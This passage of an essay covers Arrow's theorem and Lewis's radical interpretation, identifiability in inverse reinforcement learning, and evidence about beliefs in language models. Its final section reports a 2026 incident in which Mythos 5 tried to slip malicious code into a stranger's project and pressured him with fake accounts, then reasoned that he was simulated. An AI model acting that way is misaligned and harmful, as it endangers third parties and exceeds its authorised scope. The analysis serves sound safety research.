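In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, he looked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into an overall ranking and meets several modest conditions. For interpretation, they would amount to these:

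- The procedure works however the constraints rank the interpretations, and never yields a circle like the one above.
- If every constraint favours A over B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single constraint always prevails over all the others.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each constraint ranks those two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no procedure meets all the conditions. Hattiangadi argues that this theorem, or a variant of it, applies to the criteria for interpretation. If so, the physical facts and the constraints together may not settle which interpretation is best, and Lewis cannot use radical interpretation to show that they settle what Karl means.

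The theorem concerns rankings, so we might escape it by using the scores instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists now study what becomes possible when they relax Arrow's assumptions. But adding up the scores requires deciding how much weight each constraint gets. The winner has 26 points in each case, but it is A if Charity counts double, B if Rationalization does, and C if Naturalness does. Lewis never gave such weights, and it is hard to see how our shared understanding of belief could supply exact ones.

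We might instead let one constraint always prevail and use the rest only to break ties. Such a rule would be unfair to voters in an election, but that objection doesn't apply to constraints. Lewis came close to this in the passage, quoted by Weatherson, where he introduced the swapping of equivalent worlds. He put fit with evidence and behaviour "foremost", and used charity to choose among interpretations that fit equally well. The ordinary and bubble interpretations of Karl fit equally well, so charity can decide between them without being weighed against fit. The aggregation problem therefore doesn't undermine this solution to the bubble puzzle.

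As a general rule, though, strict priority gives bad results. When someone reaches for the salt and knocks over a glass, we would have to conclude that they wanted to knock it over if that interpretation fitted the movement even slightly better. We sensibly accept a worse fit to attribute a more reasonable desire, but that means weighing constraints again. Williams faces the same problem even with a single standard, because one interpretation can make someone more coherent but less responsive to evidence than another. He needs to explain which interpretation makes the person more rational.

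Lewis's credo survives the aggregation problem, since an interpretation that satisfies every constraint perfectly is at the top of every ranking, however the constraints are weighed. But as philosophers add constraints to break ties between perfect interpretations, fewer interpretations will satisfy them all perfectly, and Karl's beliefs will more often depend on a compromise that may have no uniquely correct form.

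## Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, 2000–2026

Since 2000, computer scientists have worked on the narrower problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each situation or action, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. But nobody knows which numbers would teach a robot to clean a table. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program is given examples of a person cleaning a table and searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

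Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest real-world application they know of. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. For that purpose, a reward function only has to produce good routes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are concerned with the more demanding task of finding out what a person really wants.

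The observer usually knows which states the agent can be in, which actions it can take, and how likely each action is to lead to each state. The observer also knows the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor reduces the value of future rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 received one step later is worth 9 now.

### An agent that wants nothing

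In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally and worked out which reward functions fit its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, because an agent to whom nothing matters cannot choose badly. (Lewis's Rationalization Principle also allowed a Karl who is indifferent to everything.)

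Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that make the chosen action much better than the next best one. They limited the size of rewards, since otherwise multiplying all the rewards could widen the gap without limit, and they penalised large rewards so that most would be zero. Suppose a commuter always takes the train and never the bus. Train and bus rewards of 0 and 0, 1 and 0.9, or 1 and 0 would all make the train optimal. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the widest gap comes from 1 and 0.

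Ng and Russell described these preferences as heuristics, and the preferences only loosely reflect what the agent wants. The method assigns the same rewards to a commuter who barely prefers the train as to one who hates the bus.

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward either. Experiments also cannot determine the reward's unit and zero point, but this is harmless, as it is with Karl's utilities.

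Many later researchers assume instead that agents are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. On the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. If the commuter takes the train on 80% of days, the *Q* values of the two options differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A commuter who wanted nothing would take the train on half of the days, so this assumption rules out the zero reward and lets researchers measure how strong the preference is.

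### Food or the lever

Even if an agent is noisily rational, its behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify its reward function. For example, a cat in a hall can press one of two levers. The left lever opens the kitchen, where the cat can only eat, and the right lever opens an empty garden. The cat usually presses the left one. It may want the food, or it may just like pressing that lever.

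| | Wants food | Likes the left lever |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing left | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for eating | 10 | 0 |
| Total value of pressing left | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Total value of pressing right | 0 | 0 |
| **After we swap what the levers open:** | | |
| Total value of pressing left | 0 | 9 |
| Total value of pressing right | 9 | 0 |

The change from one reward function to the other is an example of *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number *h* to each state, then adds to each action's reward the discounted *h* of the state it leads to and subtracts the *h* of the state it starts from. Here *h* is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the agent's choices stay the same. Shaping doesn't change the agent's beliefs, unlike the transformation between the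 gloomy and hopeful readings of Karla.

With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy provides only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 numbers are the values of *h*.

New data can supply further constraints. If we swap what the levers open, a cat that wants food will mostly switch to the right lever, while a cat that likes the left lever will keep pressing it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that observing a noisily rational agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines its rewards up to an added constant. Amin and Singh had shown that if the observer can design the environments freely, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically.

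Rolland and colleagues showed in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that even varied environments do not determine the reward for things the agent cannot influence. If the cat's actions do not affect the weather, they will not show how much the cat likes sunshine.

A new constraint can narrow down an agent's possible goals, just as new data can. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial-fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on the story at 0. This assumption determines all the other rewards, but the model will fit the observed behaviour perfectly even if the assumption is wrong. The mistake may show up only when the environment changes.

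Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied ambiguities that remain even with unlimited data. One of them concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a path is equally likely to lead to a dry field or a bog. The path has an average reward of 5 whether the rewards for the field and the bog are 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If somebody drains the land so that the path always leads to the field, taking it is worth 10, 5 or 0 respectively.

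Skalse and Abate found that such ambiguities do no harm as long as we use the inferred reward in the environment where we observed the behaviour, but they could not guarantee that it would work elsewhere. Rawat and Rust report an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The ant failed completely when it had learned to walk by a method that mixes up rewards with features of the environment. With a reward function from a method designed to separate them, it developed a new crawling gait.

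### Planners and rewards

All these results assume that we know how the agent turns its rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we could infer without that assumption. They used the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all their rationality, bias and forgetfulness. The planner and the reward function together produce the behaviour we observe.

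Suppose Rosa can take a peach or a lemon, and takes the peach.

| Rosa's planner | Reward for the peach | Reward for the lemon | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | the peach |
| Takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | the peach |
| Takes the peach whatever the rewards are | any number | any number | the peach |

The same trick works for any planner *p* and reward function *R*. The reversed planner, −*p*, is the one that does with any reward function what *p* would do with the negative of that function. Given −*R*, it does what *p* would do given *R*, so a perfectly rational agent with reward *R* and a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −*R* behave identically.

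Observing a cat in different environments does not resolve this ambiguity. Suppose another cat has a reward of −10 for eating and always does what brings the *least* reward. It presses the left lever in the original hall and the right one after we swap what the levers open, just as a rational cat that wants food would. The ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what Rosa would do in every possible state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

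The difference between the rational and anti-rational Rosas matters because people usually infer a reward function in order to give it to a different planner, such as a household robot that maximises reward. A robot that had learned a reward of 1 for peaches would bring Rosa peaches, while one that had learned −1 would bring her lemons. If each reward function is used only with its own planner, the two Rosas do seem to be the same person described in different notation, since wanting something just is tending to go after it.

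The reply also leaves open which of Rosa's choices are mistakes. Suppose she reaches into the wrong bag in the dark and takes out a lemon. We could say that she wanted a peach and took the lemon by mistake, or that she is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, including taking the lemon.

A robot that cannot choose between these explanations may do badly. If rewards can be anything from −1 to 1, bringing Rosa a peach could leave her 2 worse off than bringing her a lemon, because she might value peaches at −1 and lemons at 1. Bringing a lemon could be just as bad if her values are the other way round. Tossing a coin reduces the greatest expected loss only to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to generalise this, showing that whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible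 loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data, and perhaps the simplest planner and reward function would be the right ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. They argued as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour. If the shortest program for Rosa's behaviour has 10,000 bits, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 50, no pair that fits can have fewer than 9,950.
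2. We can build absurd pairs from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always does what Rosa does. If the extra instructions also take 50 bits, this pair has 10,050 and is close to the minimum.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.
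4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to separate what Rosa wants from her mistakes. That takes information that is not in her behaviour, so the reasonable pair is probably longer than the absurd ones.

The argument works only in a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. One could invent a language in which a single character stands for the reasonable pair, but only by already knowing which pair that was.

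The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one, an experiment found that the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people has to specify how much of each offer was due to bias. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to determine whether Rosa likes or dislikes peaches, because the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture.

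### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that we cannot deduce from observations. One example is that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. People often agree about what somebody wants and when that person has made a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people must share such assumptions.

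The normative assumptions needed to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour would be hard to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choices between gambles were rational.

They cite Hume, who held that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, as the philosophical source for their result. They cite neither Davidson nor David Lewis. The comparison with Hume fits if we think of Rosa's reward function as what a robot *ought* to maximise, but less well if we only want to know what Rosa wants, since that seems to be a fact about her.

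They also considered looking inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and can call or fold. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is behaving as if he has a better one. She calls, perhaps because she wants to win and is going by the cards, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and is going by his confidence. If her brain ran a program that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above 50%, we would conclude that she wanted to win. If it estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called when they were *below* 50%, we would conclude that she wanted him to win. Looking inside an agent gives us new data, but the data need interpretation too. In this case, we would first have to know that some part of the program was an estimate of her chances.

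The ambiguities so far differ in whether new data can remove them:

| What behaviour leaves open | Do varied environments settle it? | A constraint that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent wants anything | No | Noisy rationality |
| Whether the cat wants food or likes the lever | Yes, if we swap what the levers open | A known reward for one action in each state |
| Whether the walker prefers the field or the bog | Yes, if we change how often the path leads to each | A known reward for one of them |
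| Whether the cat likes sunshine | Only if the cat can affect the weather | A known reward for sunshine |
| Whether Rosa seeks peaches or fails to avoid them | No | An assumption that she tends to choose what she wants |

The results about varied environments also rely on a constraint, since they assume a kind of rationality before any data come in.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Nobody is exactly noisily rational. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating agents with known rewards and known biases. One agent, which looked no more than four steps ahead, went to a nearby reward because it could not see another one further away. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. An agent's irrationality sometimes made its rewards easier to infer when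 the observer knew what kind of irrationality it was. Assuming the wrong kind made the inferences much less accurate than the irrationality itself did.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, while a reward function and its negative are at distance 1 (unless the agent is indifferent between all policies). An assumed planner is robust to a mistake if the inferred reward always stays within some chosen distance of the true one despite the mistake. They found that very mild mistakes can lead to very large errors.

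The discount factor is one weak point. Suppose someone is equally likely to take £10 now or to wait 20 days for a prize. If their daily discount factor is 0.99, the prize is worth 10/0.99²⁰, or about £12, to them on the day it comes. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 will estimate its value at about £28.

Hong and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also constructed small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but they proved that under certain conditions the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of human planning. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is obscure and that Hong and colleagues never say whether we should expect it to hold. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, since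 a change of unit could then count as an enormous error. Until someone shows that ordinary human behaviour meets the conditions, a slightly better model of human planning may not give a better account of what people want.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the assumption of noisy rationality and described more exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined under it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results from small, finite environments to much more general ones, including those with continuous states and actions. In a given environment, behaviour determines the rewards except for potential shaping and for whatever the agent never encounters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity as "not a quirk of any particular estimator", so a better algorithm would not remove it.

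According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), once we say how good it is for the agent to be in each state at each time, exactly one reward function fits its policy. The paper narrows the choice by preferring reward functions with a simple structure, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. This preference doesn't settle what the cat wants, since each of its two possible reward functions has only one nonzero reward. A penalty on large rewards would favour the lever, because its reward is 9 rather than 10.

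*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) starts with a reward function that fits any observed behaviour, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the commuter, who takes the train 80% of the time and the bus 20%, the rewards are about −0.22 and −1.61. An agent with these rewards has no reason to plan ahead, because it expects the same total reward from every state. The paper then adds a constraint that selects one reward function from all those that fit. As in the example of the reader who gives up on a story, the accuracy of the inferred goals depends on the constraint.

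To infer rewards from behaviour, economists also have to assume something about an agent's beliefs. They often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues instead assumed the rewards and inferred the beliefs. They set a server's reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and placed some further restrictions on what servers might believe. They could then infer how each player thought the direction of a serve would affect the chance of winning.

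## Attributing beliefs and desires to language models, 2023–2026

In the 2025 tennis study, Anderson and colleagues could infer what servers believed because they assumed that servers want to win. An interpreter has no similar assumption to start from with a language model, the type of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, then train it further to give answers that raters prefer. It can write as a doctor, a pirate or a liar. Its developers can look up every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labelled with what it believes or wants, if it believes or wants anything.

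### Logging an AI system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using an AI system's behaviour and inner mechanisms to find out which propositional attitudes it has. Much existing research looks for single concepts instead. In 2024, for example, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a language model that accompanied mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

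To attribute a belief or desire to a language model, an interpreter needs to know more than which concepts are active. If *delete* and *files* are both active, the model may be representing that it should delete the files or that it shouldn't. The interpreter also needs to know whether the model believes or desires the whole proposition, because a model that represents an earthquake might expect one or have one as its goal.

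Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second program lists a system's attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log could not be complete, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, but it could include the attitudes active at the time.

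Chalmers traces this project back to radical interpretation. Lewis's version suits it better than Davidson's, which Chalmers describes as limited to behaviour. Lewis said interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, because nobody could know every physical fact about a person. Researchers can know nearly all of the corresponding facts about a language model and change its inner states to see what happens.

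Restricting interpretation to behaviour matters in less exotic cases than Block's machine with its stored replies. A model that continues a list of chess moves sensibly may be keeping track of the board, or it may have learned which moves tend to follow which. Models of either kind could make the same predictions on any list short enough to check.

### Reading a board from a network

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an experiment that tested this with Othello, a game played with black and white tiles on a 64-square board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

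The researchers then trained *probes*, which are separate, much smaller programs that guess a fact from a network's inner activity. These probes guessed whether a square was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

This shows that the network contains information about the board, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore altered the network's activity so that a probe would read a black tile on some square as white. The model then chose moves that suited a white tile there. Chalmers thinks such interventions make a much stronger case that the system represents the board. He notes that theories of mental content usually appeal to what causes a state or to what it causes, and the Othello experiment tested both.

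In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a simpler kind of probe worked well if they trained it to tell the tiles of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. "Black" and "mine" describe the same tiles on Black's turn but opposite ones on White's, so comparing the network's activity on alternate turns can favour one reading of what the network represents. Quine's rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are always present together, so no such comparison is available for them.

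Chalmers describes several limits of probing. Researchers must know the truth before they can train a probe, which is easy for a game board but hard for most things a model might have beliefs about. They also need a separate probe for each proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame this in 2024 by training one probe for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover "Greg lives in Italy". But all these probes are trained to detect something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to train one for goals.

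### Truth or what people say?

Suppose we train a probe on a thousand true and false sentences, and it learns to use a model's internal activity to tell the true ones from the false ones. The probe may be detecting what the model believes, which sentences resemble those in encyclopedias, or which ones most people would accept.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They trained the probes on ordinary sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", then tried them on negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe that detects belief ought to remain accurate on the negations, because a subject who accepts the first sentence should reject the second. The probes' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to no better than guessing.

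Lennart Bürger and colleagues answered part of this objection later that year in *Truth is Universal*. They found that probes trained only on affirmative sentences detected a mixture of truth and a second feature that reverses when a sentence is negated. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences could separate the two features and reached about 94% accuracy.

The newer probes meet the demand for coherence, but researchers still train them on sentences they have labelled true or false. An interpreter wants to know what the model believes, including where it is wrong. To tell whether a probe detects belief rather than truth or common opinion, we would need cases in which the model disagrees with both the facts and most people, and an independent way to recognise those cases. The model's actions could provide a way to do this, if they depended on the belief and not just on how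 a question was worded.

### Coining a name

Some philosophers think a language model's words cannot express beliefs of its own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a view they call *bibliotechnism*, on which language models pass on what people have written, as photocopiers and printing presses do. On this view, even a new sentence gets its meaning from earlier human texts.

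Lederman and Mahowald defend this account of new sentences but think it has trouble with new names. Suppose you describe the stray cat in your garden to a chatbot and ask it to name the cat. It suggests "Admiral Crumpet" and adds that Admiral Crumpet probably has another home. The name seems to refer to your cat, but nobody had used it for that cat before, so it can't have inherited this reference from earlier texts.

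The name's reference would be easy to explain if the chatbot had intended to name your cat. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, interpretationists can accept this explanation if attributing intentions to the chatbot explains its behaviour well. Interpretationism, as they understand it, doesn't require any particular inner mechanism, and it allows very simple creatures to have attitudes without being conscious. A bibliotechnist could reply that *you* gave the name its reference by describing the cat and asking for a name. That seems plausible when a person adopts the name, but less so if one program invents it and only other programs use it.

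By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs would have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. They also reject the reply that a model could borrow meanings by deferring to human speakers, as someone who can't tell elms from beeches may still use "elm" to mean elms. Both sides connect meaning with intention, so the dispute depends on whether we should be more confident that the chatbot's new name, "Admiral Crumpet", refers to the cat or that the chatbot has no intentions.

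Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires in two. They argue that models have inner representations of the world by the standards of most leading theories, since their inner states carry information about things, affect what the models do and result from selection during training. They leave open whether models also have stable enough dispositions to act. They think this depends mainly on whether what a model writes is consistent enough for goals to be the best explanation of it, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

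There are reasons to doubt a language model's consistency. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave answers that fit the change, such as advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when other researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply the tower's name. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would have thought of the name. Chalmers compares such cases to "in-between" belief in people, when someone has no definite opinion but gives different answers in different contexts.

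*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way. Further evidence could defeat that reason. The paper recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

### Who is speaking?

A model might play a medieval physician at one user's request and write that bleeding cures fevers, while at the same moment telling another user that bleeding does no good. If we interpret the model as a single subject, it is either contradicting itself or insincere in at least one conversation. We could instead interpret each conversation separately and find a physician whose beliefs were reasonable for his time and a modern adviser who disagrees with him.

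Charity can't choose between these approaches, because it tells us how to interpret a subject after we have decided what the subject is. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that Chalmers considers in later work:

- the model itself, which is the same in every conversation;
- the hardware that runs it, although one machine may serve many conversations and one conversation may move between machines;
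- a "virtual instance" of the model, which may be spread over several machines;
- a *thread*, the sequence of such instances that continues one conversation.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says the best candidate for a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. He calls it a quasi-agent with *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it does. With this term, people can study what a model does without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. Congdon objects that someone must eventually say whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

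Jonathan Birch denies that a character in a conversation can have a mind. He argues, as Keeling and Street (2026) explain, that several copies of a model, or several models, may help produce a single character, so there is no one thing for the character to be. This argument is stronger against Lewis than against Dennett, who holds that a pattern in what the character says can be real however many machines produce it. Lewis takes beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, but the machines mainly pass on the text of the conversation so far. He would therefore have to locate the character's beliefs in the combination of that text and the model that reads it.

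Once we choose the thread as the subject of interpretation, we still have to decide how charitable to be. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we consider what we would have believed in the subject's circumstances, and a chatbot's circumstances are unusual. It may have no clock, no senses and no memory of any other conversation. Suppose its training text ends in 2024 and a user asks it, after the 2026 final, who won the latest World Cup. Naming the 2022 winner would be an understandable mistake, but much less so if the user had just mentioned the 2026 result.

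If Karl's remarks are mostly true and consistent, that is a good reason to think he has beliefs, because little else could explain it. The same finding is weaker evidence for a language model, because a system trained to imitate human writing would produce mostly true and consistent remarks even if nothing in it worked like a belief. An interpreter should therefore give more weight to what imitation alone would not predict, such as the effect of altering the Othello model's internal representation of the board, or a plan that a language model carries out over hundreds of steps.

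### A price for a life

Ramsey and Davidson inferred desires from preferences, and researchers can easily ask a chatbot for its preferences thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, gave models pairs of them and required an answer of A or B. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not count as a preference.

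They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that a model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

> Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 1 and a model chooses *x* 84% of the time, the utilities differ by about 1. If it chooses *x* 60% of the time, they differ by about 0.25.

The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest ones, the probability that preferences among three outcomes were circular was below 1%. The fitted utilities also implied trade-offs that nobody had intended. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one Japanese life appeared to be worth about ten American lives.

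Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that results of this kind depend heavily on how the researchers ask. When they repeated the comparison of lives and let GPT-4o say it had no preference, it usually did. The model may be indifferent, or it may have learned that declining to rank lives is the polite answer. Either way, a forced choice can turn a trivial leaning into an exchange rate, because the formula assigns a utility difference of 0.25 to a 60–40 split whether the split comes from a weak desire or from the sound of a word.

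The fitted utilities describe what a model says it would choose. Even perfectly consistent choices would not show whether the model seeks what it ranks highly, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave about planners and rewards. To find out, we have to observe what the model does when its actions affect the outcome.

### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring their ability to break into computers. It asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code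 into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were fictional, it might have been careful about real people but failed to recognise that these people were real. If it didn't believe this, it was willing to harm a stranger to finish a task. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's researchers as saying in August that they were unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario". The model's written reasoning was also inconclusive. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a passage in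 which the model concluded that the website was probably real but still treated the developers as part of the test.

To separate the two explanations, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with different information:

1. On long tasks, a model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers produced a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
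2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program with no internet access invented realistic results for its actions.
4. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

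With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

### What the replays ruled out

The replays count strongly against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. They also show that it could draw the right conclusion from the information, since it did so when asked.

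A small calculation shows what else they exclude. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to the model and harming a real person costs it 20. If its credence that the maintainer is real is *p*, attacking has an expected utility of 1 − 20*p*, so it should stop once *p* exceeds 0.05. Sixteen clarifications ought to raise *p* far above that. We therefore can't say that Mythos 5 strongly objects to harming people, adjusts its beliefs to the evidence and acts on the beliefs it states. At least one of these must be false, and several interpretations remain:

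| Interpretation | While attacking, does it believe the maintainer is real? | What the interpretation has trouble explaining |
|---|---|---|
| It cares too little about the harm | Yes | Why it so often argues that the maintainer is simulated |
| Its aim distorts its reasoning | No | Why it often answers correctly when asked |
| It doesn't consider the question | It has no active belief about it | Attacks that follow explicit reasoning about harm |
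| It thinks the whole replay is simulated | No | Why it says that an attack would harm a real person |

The last interpretation is hard to dismiss because a model that thought the replays were simulated would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of their main analysis for this reason. In a broader set of tests, it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10% of runs, and it stated more often that the internet services were real than that they were simulated.

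Inattention probably explains part of the behaviour. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Lewis's Manifestation Principle normally lets us infer a firm belief from what someone would say if asked. But here the question may have prompted the model to form a belief that played no part in its actions.

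Järviniemi and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model's aim distorts its reasoning, and they call this a form of motivated reasoning. They list 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file intended for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Others were circular. For instance, Mythos 5 argued that the test's designers must control the maintainer because otherwise its own plan would not be a legitimate way to solve the test. All the clearly bad arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same company.

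The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had made an honest mistake would show the same pattern. The maintainer was real, so anyone arguing that he was simulated would need bad arguments, while there were good arguments that he was real. Another result is harder to explain as an honest mistake. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the replays with 16 clarifications, it said more and more often as the task went on that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

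If motivated reasoning is the right explanation, it limits what any replay can show. A replay changes a subject's evidence to change its beliefs, then tests whether its actions change too. This works only if the subject's beliefs follow the evidence regardless of its aims. A subject that believes whatever suits its task will behave like one that knows the truth and doesn't care, and Lewis's Principle of Charity would count against both interpretations.

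Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another possibility, that training had made Mythos 5 careful when answering questions but less careful during long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of its training. This explanation would fit the view of an interpreter who assigns attitudes to threads, since the model answers the question and continues the task in different threads with the same history. But someone who wants to know whether the model is safe can't treat the two threads as unrelated.

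### The same restraint for different reasons

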